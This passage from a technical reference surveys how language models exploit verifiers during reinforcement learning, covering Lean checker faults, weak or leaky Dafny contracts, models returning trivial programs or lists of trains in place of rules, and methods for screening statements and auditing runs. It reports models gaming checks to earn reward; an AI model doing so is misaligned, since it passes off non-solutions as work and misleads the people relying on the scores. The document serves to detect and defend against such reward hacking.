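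Tolerances can also make a checker accept false solutions. The equations $xy = 1$ and $x = 0$ have no common solution, but a checker that allows an error of one millionth in each accepts $x = 10^{-7}$ and $y = 10^7$. Rounding can have the same effect without any deliberate tolerance, because the standard 64-bit floating-point format stores $10^{16} + 1$ and $10^{16}$ as the same number.

A smooth, approximate score can still be the right guide for the search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), one problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, a count of touching pairs. Because cylinders that nearly touch are useful steps towards a solution but don't solve the problem, the approximate score has to stay separate from the final check, which should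 use exact numbers or proven error bounds.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A checker for satisfying assignments is trivial, but a proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment can be enormous. Such a proof is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. For example, if a formula has the clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", the first two give "A" and the last two give "not A", which contradict each other. For a hard formula the list may contain millions of clauses, so programmers write checkers with complicated shortcuts to save time, and any of these shortcuts may contain a bug.

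A common arrangement uses two programs. A fast, unverified program reads the proof and adds hints, such as which earlier clauses justify each new one. A slower, simpler program then follows the hints and checks every step. Someone can prove in a proof assistant that this second program accepts only formulas with no solution. A bug in the fast program can then produce wrong hints and cause a false reject, but never a false accept, so a model that finds such a bug during training earns no reward from it.

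### Defences and their costs

Searching the text for forbidden words takes almost no compute, but it is the weakest defence because it finds only exploits that somebody already knows. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, which blocks that particular exploit. The ban also rejects the rare valid proof in which `apply?` finds a lemma that finishes the goal, though a model can learn to name the lemma instead.

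Lean's `#print axioms` command checks the finished theorem instead of the proof's text. The reward function should accept a proof only if the command returns a list containing nothing beyond the three standard axioms. Rejecting only lists that contain `sorryAx` would let through `native_decide` and any axiom that the model had declared itself. An error message must also count as a rejection. In Lean 4.9.0, the command would have exposed the DeepSeek exploit by returning an error that the theorem did not exist.

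Comparing the proved statement with the original requires compiling a trusted copy of the original separately and looking up the theorem in the environment that the submission produced. The comparison catches a theorem that is missing or that the model has changed, but it occasionally rejects a valid submission because a harmless difference makes two equal statements look different.

Rechecking passes the compiled theorems through a kernel again. The tool lean4checker does this with Lean's own kernel, and Rute calls it the gold standard in general. Code in a file can alter the environment directly and add a theorem that the kernel never approved, which rechecking catches. But rechecking can't test a theorem that is missing from the compiled output, so on its own it would have missed the DeepSeek exploit.

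The table shows which of these three defences catches each fault when used alone:

| Fault | Axiom list | Statement comparison | Kernel recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem dropped by Lean 4.9.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Placeholder in Lean 4.15.0 | yes | no | no |
| Wrong axiom list in a 4.19.0 candidate | no | yes | no |
| REPL that skipped the kernel | yes | yes | yes |
| Theorem inserted by code in the file | no | no | yes |
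| Easier theorem under the same name | no | yes | no |

All three catch the REPL's fault because each begins by compiling the whole file. Each of the other faults gets past at least one of them, and none catches all six. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator, a tool from the Lean community that checks submissions against a conservative set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`. They caution that it does not settle every question of trust, and they want the strictest available checking in the training reward as well as the final evaluation.

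A recheck with Lean's own kernel repeats any mistake in that kernel. If a second kernel, written by someone else from the same rules and preferably in another language, also checks the proof, a false proof passes only if both kernels have faults that let it through. A formally verified checker gives more assurance, since a proof covers every input. Someone has to write and maintain the second program, and exporting each proof in a form that it can read takes time. Divisor checkers need little of this work, because the three-line argument that the checker is sound can be formalised in Lean and a second programmer can write another version in minutes.

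Exact arithmetic does for numerical certificates what the kernel does for proofs. The checker stores numbers as whole numbers or fractions and never rounds them, but the numbers grow. Squaring a fraction doubles its digits, so ten squarings make it about a thousand times as long. Interval arithmetic avoids this growth by keeping a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. For example, the lower bounds 1.414 and 1.732 prove that $\sqrt2 + \sqrt3$ exceeds 3.14. Intervals can prove that one number is larger than another but not that two rounded numbers are equal, so a task with equations needs exact values or a separate argument that a true solution lies nearby.

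Isolation protects the checking programs. Compiling a Lean file runs any code the model put in it, and that code could change what Lean prints. The final check should therefore happen in a separate process that reads the compiled theorem and runs nothing the model wrote. The model's code must also be unable to write to the file or channel that holds the verdict. A second process for the final check takes more time or memory than AXLE's separation of requests, because it has to load the library again or keep it in memory.

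Most of these checks need to run only on outputs that the ordinary check has accepted. In DeepSeek's training, the model wrote 8,192 proofs in each iteration, 32 for each of 256 problems. If a fifth of them passed, a second check that took as long as the first would add a fifth to the checking time. One participant in Rute's thread argued that labs should run the extra checks from the beginning rather than find a fault after spending the training compute. The checks also matter more in training than in evaluation, because a false proof accepted in training changes the model as well as the score.

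### What remains trusted

After all of these checks, a user still has to trust that the rules of the logic and the three standard axioms are consistent. Mathematicians have strong reasons to believe this, but Lean cannot prove its own consistency. The user also has to trust that at least one of the kernels is correct, along with the compiler, operating system and processor used to build and run it. A formally verified checker moves some of this trust to the proof assistant used to verify it.

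The reward also depends on small pieces of ordinary code, including a program that looks up the theorem and compares it with the trusted copy, and another that records the verdict as a reward. A mistake in either can reward an output that should fail, even if the earlier checks work. Both can be tested with an empty file, a proof that uses `sorry`, a correct proof of another theorem and a file that crashes Lean, all of which should fail. These tests take little time and should run again after every upgrade, since the faulty axiom list came from a newer version of Lean and an older version had given the correct one.

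None of these defences tests whether the trusted copy of the statement is correct. If that copy omits a condition or uses the wrong definition, every check can work perfectly and still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

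## Valid certificates of the wrong statement

A sound checker checks the statement it is given, which may not be the one its author intended. Suppose a school encodes its timetable as a logical formula and forgets the condition that no teacher can be in two rooms at once. Any satisfying assignment is then a valid certificate, even if it double-books a teacher and the school can't use the timetable. Tan makes the same distinction for Dafny. A program that the verifier accepts satisfies $\varphi_{\text{given}}$, the specification in the file, but it may not satisfy $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$, the task that somebody wanted done.

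The risk of a wrong statement is small for greatest common divisors because one statement covers every instance, and a person can confirm once that it matches the definition. In Dafny and Lean, each instance has its own statement, so a training set of a thousand tasks has a thousand statements that could be wrong. Language models often wrote these statements by translating them from English or another formal language.

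### Weak, leaky and editable statements

A statement is *weak* if wrong outputs satisfy it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny method that should return the largest number in a list, but whose contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. The correct program meets this contract, but so does one that returns 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Dafny proves that the program's outputs meet the contract, but not that the contract rules out other outputs. The most extreme example is the contract `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

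Assumptions can also make a statement vacuous. If a Dafny contract requires an input to be both positive and negative, no input qualifies, so Dafny accepts any program. Likewise, a Lean theorem with contradictory hypotheses can be proved whatever its conclusion.

A statement is *leaky* if it contains the answer. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks how many numbers in a list fall below a threshold. The contract defined the right count with an expression that Lean can run, and the model returned that expression. The count was correct, but the model had written no algorithm and had almost nothing to prove. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted step-by-step programs with loops and changing variables. Their system solved 75.1 percent of Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks, but the rate fell to 51.9 percent when they had a language model judge reject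 solutions that only wrapped a ready-made computation. Part of that drop may come from the judge's mistakes, so it only roughly measures how much the leaks had helped.

*CLEVER* (2025), another Lean benchmark, tries to prevent leaks by writing specifications that Lean can reason about but can't run. For example, it defines the Fibonacci numbers through a relation between a position and a value. Gloeckle and colleagues object that a model can easily recover the recursive program from the relation.

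A statement is *editable* if the model can change it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) list the ways they expected models to cheat when writing verified programs from a contract. A model could replace the contract's guarantees with `ensures true`, so they didn't let models alter the contract. A model could also open a comment in one block of code and close it in a later block, so that Dafny would ignore the contract in between. They never saw a model do this.

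Blocking edits to the specification is impossible when the model's job is to write it. *Re:Form* (2025) trains such models and analyzes 115 failures by one of them. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, in 51 Dafny could not verify it, and in only 4 was it trivial. A filter for trivial specifications such as `ensures true` would therefore have caught very few of these failures.

### Tan's Dafny experiment

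Tan started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. His tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems that Bursuc and colleagues had translated into Dafny. He trained on 618 of them and held back 265 for validation. Each prompt contained an English description of the task, a formal contract and an empty method for the model to fill in. The model made eight attempts per task. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the code verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise.

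With one attempt per validation task, the average reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks kept rising to 0.752. The run made about 200,000 calls to Dafny.

The 0.581 score includes credit for programs that only compiled, but that credit accounts for at most five percentage points. Let $v$ be the fraction of programs that verified and $b$ the fraction that only compiled, so that $v + 0.1b = 0.581$. Then $v$ is 58.1 percent if none of the failures compiled, and about 53.4 percent if all of them did, since in that case $b = 1 - v$. The larger doubt is whether the verified programs did what the English descriptions asked.

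### Zero cowbells and a farm's area

Tan looked at what the model had written and found contracts that it could meet without solving the task. One task, about packing cowbells, supplied a list of sizes and two other numbers. The contract's only guarantee was that the result is not negative, and the model's whole program was one line:

```dafny
ensures result >= 0     // all that the contract guarantees
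result := 0;            // the model's program
```

Dafny correctly verifies the program, but the program is useless for packing cowbells because it gives the same answer for every list.

In another task, the model had to compute the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken away. The contract defined the right answer through a helper function, and the function was there for the program to call:

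```dafny
// supplied with the task: RemainingFarmArea(a, b) is a*b - a - b + 1
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);   // the model's program
```

Tan calls both cases *specification hacking*, but their harms differ. The cowbell program gives wrong answers. The farm program gives the right area every time, using the same formula a careful programmer would have written without seeing the helper. The harm there is that training updates reinforce a function call. Dafny lets programmers mark a helper as *ghost*, so contracts can refer to it but compiled code cannot call it. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions for this purpose and call them a partial remedy. On the farm task, a model could still copy the formula from the helper's body.

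There is little evidence of how often this happened. Tan inspected only five of the 265 validation prompts, the ones whose outputs the training program had logged at each checkpoint. If those five were a random sample and the model had exploited two of them, the true share of exploited tasks could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The verified programs for these prompts were short, and the model's outputs settled early and barely changed afterwards. Both observations fit Tan's diagnosis, but a model would also write short, stable programs for easy tasks it had learned to solve.

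### Strict success and hack rate

Tan separates two measures of success. A *raw pass* is any program that Dafny verifies. A *strict success* must also leave the protected parts of the task unchanged and avoid commands that switch verification off:

$$\text{StrictSuccess} = \text{RawPass} \wedge \text{SpecPreserved} \wedge \text{NoForbiddenConstructs}.$$

The protected parts are the method's name and types, its `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and any annotations about termination or about which memory the method may touch. Changing `ensures sorted(a)` to `ensures true` fails this test, and so does adding a requirement that the list be empty. The *hack rate* is the share of raw passes that are not strict successes:

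$$\text{HackRate} = \Pr[\text{StrictSuccess} = 0 \mid \text{RawPass} = 1].$$

Both worked cases are strict successes. The model left the contracts alone and used no forbidden command, so neither program would raise the hack rate, which detects edited statements but not weak or leaky ones. Tan's reward function already gave no reward to programs that failed similar tests, so the hack rate among rewarded programs would have stayed near zero however many bad contracts the model had found. Tan does not report that rate.

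### Filtering the contracts and training again

For his next run, Tan started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. He also allowed contracts that gave away a little of the solution, but a misprint in the thesis makes the exact limit unclear.

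The filter left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It kept 29 percent of the tasks from APPS and 58 percent of those from other sources, so the first run had probably drawn on the worst part of the benchmark. That run may also have included tasks that Bursuc and colleagues rejected, because it used 883 tasks, the same number they had translated from APPS before their quality checks removed 206.

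Training on the filtered tasks went badly. Tan then tried a different setup, in which a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure.

| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, APPS tasks | Average reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7 billion, filtered tasks | Average reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
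| 30 billion, filtered tasks | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The fall from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't show how much of the first score came from exploits, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the tasks came from more varied sources, and the model had to answer in a new format. Tan reads the lower scores as a stricter and more trustworthy signal. That is plausible for the best checkpoint, where between 16 and 25 percent of programs passed verification.

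A model whose programs always compile but never verify earns 0.1, so the final score of 0.097 is consistent with no verified programs at all. The reward on the training tasks had also dropped, from 0.197 to 0.090. The bonus for compiling may have led the model to write programs that compile but don't verify.

The thesis's abstract compares two different measures when it reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent in the last step. The 9.7 is the smaller model's average reward on one attempt, and the 31.1 is the larger model's verified share within four attempts. It is fairer to compare results within the last run, where training raised the verified share from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. Tan warns that several things changed at once. Dafny's messages seem to have contributed little directly. In 320 logged validation runs, the model verified 87 programs on the first attempt and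 only 3 after a failure.

### Lists in place of rules

Models can also exploit a weak statement when no program or proof is involved. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The rule works as a certificate because a program can apply it to every train and compare the results with the labels.

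Some models wrote "train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound" and so on, and the checker accepted it. The checker establishes that the output gives these trains the right labels, and a list does that. The task's author wanted a pattern that would also hold for other trains.

To tell rules from lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, keep colours, lengths and other properties unchanged, and run the same output again. They call this *isomorphic perturbation testing*, because the renamed task has the same structure as the original. In an example with two trains, train0 has a red car called car0 and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. Renaming turns train0 into t1 and car0 into c1.

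| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | accepted | accepted |
| train0 is eastbound | accepted | rejected, since no train has that name |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | accepted | rejected, since no car has that name |

The last output is a list written as a rule. GPT-5 produced one with many alternatives, each naming a particular car.

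The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. A *shortcut* is an output that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones.

| Model | Hardest tier, solved with a real rule | Hardest tier, passed by a shortcut | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 32 |
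| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary checker would have ranked these models in the wrong order. On the hardest tier, it accepted about 77 percent of GPT-5 nano's outputs and 50 percent of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 nano found a real rule only 3 percent of the time.

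Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained on verifiable rewards, but their comparison between models supports this only weakly. They only presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models with such training took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the overall trend towards more shortcuts on harder tasks largely reflects one small model. The researchers also stress that GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but it also found the real rule more often, on 8 percent of the hardest tasks at low effort and 44 percent at high effort.

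Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps with the same data and settings, using the ordinary checker to reward one and the checker with new names to reward the other. In the first run, both checkers gave similar scores until about step 250. The ordinary checker's score then kept rising while the score from the checker with new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. If every output scores either 0 or 10, roughly a third of the model's outputs were shortcuts by then. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

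There was only one run for each checker, on one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The near-zero gap is a comparison between the two checkers, so it also can't reveal an exploit that passes both. For example, a model could describe every eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming doesn't change those properties, so the list would still pass, but it wouldn't help classify a new train. If the task generator keeps the rule it used to label the trains, the checker can catch such lists by testing the output on fresh trains labelled by the same rule.

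### Did the model do anything wrong?

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful outputs by hand, five for each combination of language and source. About 9 percent of the contracts were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. They write that the models "correctly" gave trivial solutions when the contracts were weak. They consider a bad contract a valid task, though not the one its author intended, and place the responsibility on whoever writes the contracts.

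This reply is convincing for their own experiments, where the models saw the formal contract and, in the main runs, no English description. Returning zero was a correct answer to the only task they were given. The reply is less convincing for the two training studies. Tan's prompts included the English description, so the model could have known that always returning zero cowbells was not the intended solution. Helff and colleagues explicitly asked for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains. In both studies the prompt included the intended task, but the reward did not take it into account.

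Helff and colleagues go further and suggest that lists disguised as rules show a pressure to conceal the exploit. The ordinary checker can't create this pressure, because it rewards plain and disguised lists equally. The disguise might come from the prompt, which asks for a rule, or from some other part of GPT-5's training that outsiders can't see.

The remedy is much the same whoever is to blame. To penalise a trivial solution automatically, the training program needs a test that recognises one, and anyone who has that test can build it into the contract or the checker, as with the renaming test. The people who supply the statements and the reward therefore have to do this work, even if one thinks the model should have known better.

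It is harder to make sure a statement is the intended one when nobody wrote it by hand. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate contracts between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. They had another model compare each translation with its source, partly to catch translators that had replaced a complex guarantee with `ensures true`. A translator that keeps revising until the verifier accepts its file can succeed by weakening the contract, just as a model in training can.

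### Screening statements before training

Some bad statements reveal themselves to a few cheap tests, and the first is whether anything can satisfy the statement at all. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), which trained on automatically translated theorems, found at least 20 percent of them incorrect even after quality filtering. It searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, so a proof of either one ended the search. Gloeckle and colleagues do the same for contracts. If $P$ is the precondition and $Q$ the guarantee, a contract is impossible when

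$$\exists x\;\big(P(x) \wedge \forall y\;\neg Q(x,y)\big),$$

that is, when some permitted input has no permitted output. Nearly all their models proved this for 12 of Verina's 189 tasks. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than impossible guarantees because they make every output pass, and the test for them is to find at least one input that meets the precondition.

The next check is to try trivial solutions on each statement. For Lean, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) runs standard tactics such as `aesop`, `decide` and `norm_num` on each statement and flags it as trivial if one of them finishes the proof. This flagged six of 24 test statements, including $2 + 2 = 4$. It did not flag the claim that a number is even exactly when 2 divides it, which is close to a definition. For Dafny, a script can submit a fixed set of programs to every contract, such as ones that return 0, 1, an empty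 list, one of the inputs, or the result of a helper function. This would have flagged both of Tan's worked cases. Running twenty such programs on each of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks would take 46,680 checks, less than a quarter of the number in Tan's first run.

Contracts that reject lazy programs may still allow subtler mistakes. Huang and colleagues test them with outputs known to be wrong. They run the correct program on an input, change the result, and ask whether the contract rejects the changed pair. For the method that finds the largest number, they compare the weak contract with a stronger one, which also requires the result to be an element of any list that isn't empty:

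| Input | Wrong output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | allows | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | allows | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | 99 | allows | allows |

The weak contract rejects a quarter of the wrong outputs, and the stronger one rejects three quarters. The last row shows that even the stronger contract does not constrain the output for empty lists, for which the program returns −1. Huang and colleagues built these tests to reward models that write contracts, but the tests can also screen existing contracts. They depend on a correct program, because if the program has a bug, the tests count the buggy output as right.

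Another approach changes the program instead of its output. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) introduces small faults into verified programs and checks them again with Dafny. If a faulty program still verifies, its contract may be too weak, but a person has to check because some changes don't affect what a program does. Amaral ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs, examined some of the surviving faults by hand, and found five weak contracts, about one for every 241 lines of code.

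*DafnyCert* (2026) removes much of that work by searching for a second program that verifies against the same contract, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The second program and the input certify that the contract is weak, and a checker needs only to verify that program and run both. For the cowbells, the program that returns 0 would work, with any input whose right answer isn't 0. The method assumes that each input has only one right output. It would wrongly flag a contract for 240 and 46 that accepts any valid $u$ and $v$ as weak, because $(-9, 47)$ and $(14, -73)$ are both right.

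None of these tests compares the statement with the English description, so a contract can pin down one output for every input and still describe the wrong task. Comparing the two requires a person or a language model. Tan's filter relied on a model's scores. *Aristotle* (2025), a theorem-proving system that also learns from automatically translated statements, uses a model to judge whether formal proofs are faithful to the informal ones and drops those that aren't. Such judges make mistakes, but a judge that runs only before training is safer than one that supplies the reward, because the model being trained can't learn which outputs the judge wrongly accepts. It can still exploit any bad statements the judge let through.

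People should also read a random sample. If 9 percent of the contracts are weak, as in the inspection by Bursuc and colleagues, someone who reads 30 has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one weak contract. If a reader finds no fault in 60, the true share is probably below 5 percent. Published benchmarks need this check as much as new data does. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited CLEVER and needed a corrected copy of the benchmark before it could run its experiments.

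A bad contract found in screening can be repaired or dropped. Repair keeps the task, which matters when only 919 are left for training. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) examines 14 faulty reference solutions in an older Dafny dataset, and in 12 of them the guarantees were too weak. Stronger guarantees fixed eight, and a test of whether the program and contract match confirmed the fixes. In another case, Dafny timed out on the stronger guarantee. A stronger contract is harder to prove, so a repaired task may need to move to a later stage of the curriculum.

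## How exploits spread in training and how to audit a run

Screening removes many weak statements and checker faults before training, and training then searches for the ones that remain. It finds them most easily on hard instances. Suppose that on one such instance the model writes a genuine certificate in 0.01 percent of its attempts and an exploit in 0.1 percent. The checker accepts 0.11 percent of the attempts, and 91 percent of those are exploits. The *hacked share*, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are exploits, rises with difficulty even if the exploit is equally rare everywhere:

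| Genuine certificates | Exploits | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of attempts | 0.1% of attempts | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| none exist | 0.1% | 100% |

GRPO adds to the problem by giving extra weight to a lone pass in a group. Lone passes come mostly from hard instances, where they are most likely to be exploits.

Testing before training is unlikely to catch a rare exploit. If an exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, someone who reads 100 of the starting model's outputs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Tan's first Dafny run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, so an exploit with that starting rate would have come up about 200 times. Each rewarded appearance also makes the next one more likely.

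### A toy model of one exploit and many instances

An exploit often works on many instances, while a genuine certificate solves only one. The toy model below is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it on a real run.

Take $N$ instances, all equally likely in training. On each one the model writes a genuine certificate, an exploit or a rejected output. The same exploit works everywhere, so a single parameter $h$ controls it. Genuine skill does not transfer, so instance $i$ has its own parameter $g_i$. The probabilities on instance $i$ are

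$$p_G = \frac{e^{g_i}}{1 + e^{g_i} + e^{h}}, \qquad p_H = \frac{e^{h}}{1 + e^{g_i} + e^{h}}.$$

Let every $g_i$ start at the same value, and write $p = p_G + p_H$ for the acceptance rate. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{acc}}{\partial g_i} = \frac{p_G\,(1-p)}{N}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{acc}}{\partial h} = p_H\,(1-p).$$

Changing $g_i$ helps on one instance in $N$, whereas changing $h$ helps on all of them. The ratio of exploits to genuine certificates is $e^{h - g_i}$, and training changes its exponent at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G/N)$. The exploit therefore gains on genuine certificates once

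$$p_H > \frac{p_G}{N}.$$

With 1,000 instances and a genuine pass rate of 10 percent, the threshold is 0.01 percent, or one attempt in ten thousand.

If the exploit starts at 0.1 percent of outputs, it takes about 1,100 units of training time (learning rate times steps) to reach 10 percent and fewer than 20 more to reach half. By then, the genuine rate has fallen to between 5 and 6 percent. Someone watching only the acceptance rate would see little change for most of the run, then a sudden improvement.

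Both assumptions are extreme. If the exploit works on only $K$ of the instances, $K$ replaces $N$ in the threshold. If skill transfers fully, as it nearly does for divisors because Euclid's algorithm solves every pair, the exploit gains only when it is already more common than genuine certificates. Lean theorems presumably fall between these extremes. In the training experiment by Helff and colleagues, the gap between the two checkers opened only after about 250 steps, which is consistent with a slow start but also with other explanations.

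### The growth condition

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that covers any model. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_R$ be the gradients of the logarithms of three probabilities, those of writing a genuine certificate, an exploit and a rejected output. Let $q$ be the hacked share. When the parameters follow the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, the hacked share grows if and only if

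$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

They call the term with $q$ *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it exists because exploits make up a fraction $q$ of the outputs that training reinforces. If the gradients stay the same, the bias grows with $q$, so exploits can lead to more exploits.

The other term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can be positive or negative. It is positive when features that are more common in genuine certificates than in rejected outputs are even more common in exploits. For example, genuine Lean proofs might use powerful search tactics more often than rejected proofs do, and exploits might use them more often still. Learning to use those tactics would then favour exploits. The term is negative, and may outweigh the bias, when learning to write genuine certificates moves the model away from exploits.

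In the toy model the leakage is $-1/N$ and the bias is $q(1 + 1/N)$, so the condition becomes $q > 1/(N+1)$, the same threshold as before. Only the leakage protects genuine certificates, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of instances grows.

A growing hacked share doesn't immediately mean worse results. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls only when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

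that is, when the loss from the shift towards exploits exceeds the gain from rising acceptance. In the toy model with 1,000 instances and a 10 percent genuine rate, the exploit gains from 0.01 percent onwards, but genuine certificates only start to decline when it reaches about 0.95 percent. Moya and colleagues saw the same delay in small simulated tasks. With a starting hacked share of 10 percent, acceptance and correctness rose together for as long as they recorded. With 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell from the start. A run that is improving on an honest test may therefore already be on its way to getting worse.

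The analysis assumes a fixed checker that accepts every correct output, and describes one moment in training. Real runs add sampling noise, finite steps and optimisers such as Adam, so the condition is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting a particular run.

### Why the training record cannot reveal false accepts

A training program can log every instance, output, verdict, gradient and parameter value. Moya and colleagues prove that even this complete record is not enough to determine whether the checker is accepting wrong outputs.

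Suppose two hypothetical training runs have the same checker, starting model and random choices, but every accepted output is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The training program receives only the checker's verdicts, which are the same in both runs, so it takes the same steps and writes the same log. Any test computed from the log therefore gives the same result for both runs, and collecting more data from the same checker doesn't help distinguish them.

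Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't identify which ones. Suppose the genuine certificates in one scenario are the exploits in another, and vice versa. Both scenarios produce the same log, so a monitor that uses only the log to label a given output must be wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no rule that adjusts training using only the log can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer genuine certificates. This includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which limits how much the exploit rate can change but not whether it rises or falls.

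The result assumes that the verdicts are the only information available. A soundness proof adds information, and so does a person who reads a Lean proof and sees that it contains no argument. Here, an audit is any check on accepted outputs that uses information the reward didn't.

### Test accuracy is a poor guide

One piece of outside information, the checker's accuracy on a test set before training, can mislead. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of programs and language models that compare mathematical answers with a key. When the rule-based programs accepted a strong model's answer, they were right more than 99 percent of the time, but they rejected many correct answers. Language-model checkers accepted some of those. A language-model checker trained for the study scored higher on the test set than off-the-shelf models,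 yet the model in training exploited it more. Most of the language-model checkers were also easy to fool with inserted blank characters or garbled text.

A test set contains outputs that models typically write, but training soon leads a model to write different ones. Milikic and colleagues' predictors of Lean's verdict failed for this reason.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features of a request that explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked it. A program can compute exactly which features mattered, so the researchers know the true score of every explanation. They trained the model on deliberately faulty versions of that score.

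One faulty version of the checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision and didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to name almost every feature. After 150 steps, the faulty score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score had raised the true score to 0.871.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each faulty checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its errors tended to be too generous or too harsh. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure. Models exploited generous checkers, whereas random errors only weakened learning. A checker that looked only at the final decision preferred the worse explanation half the time. Nearly every attempt passed it, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no update. The size of the damage did not replicate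 across models and settings, so the method predicts the kind of failure but not its severity.

Programmers can adapt this to certificates by writing down wrong outputs that the model could easily produce, such as copied inputs, empty proofs and padded lists, and seeing which ones the checker accepts. A single false accept among these matters more than a high average score.

### Random re-checks

During the run, the basic audit is to draw accepted outputs at random and put each one through a stronger checker, such as the independent kernels described earlier or a person. If the hacked share is $f$, then $n$ random audits all miss with probability $(1-f)^n$. To find at least one exploit with 95 percent confidence,

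$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)},$$

which for $f = 0.01$ is 298.1, so 299 audits.

| Hacked share | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Three divided by the share is a good approximation. If the stronger checker recognises only 80 percent of exploits, the 299 becomes 373.

In the toy run, the hacked share is 1 percent at the start, and genuine certificates start to decline about 1,000 units of training time later. An early audit of 300 outputs would therefore probably catch the exploit well before it did much harm. A clean audit doesn't show that later checkpoints are clean, because the hacked share climbs so fast at the end, so it makes sense to repeat the audit at regular intervals.

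The formula also assumes independent outputs, and exploits tend to cluster. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that passed the tests used as the reward but failed a more thorough set. About 48 percent were actually wrong. Because the failures clustered by task, the 95 percent interval ran from 36 to 61 percent, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give. Auditing one accepted output from each of 300 instances is therefore better than auditing ten from each of 30. Hard instances should have their own sample, since the hacked share is probably highest there.

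Many of the other programs in that set were not exploits. In some cases the thorough tests were faulty or used inputs that the task didn't allow, and in others the program ran out of time. When two checkers disagree, someone still has to look at the output and decide which checker is right.

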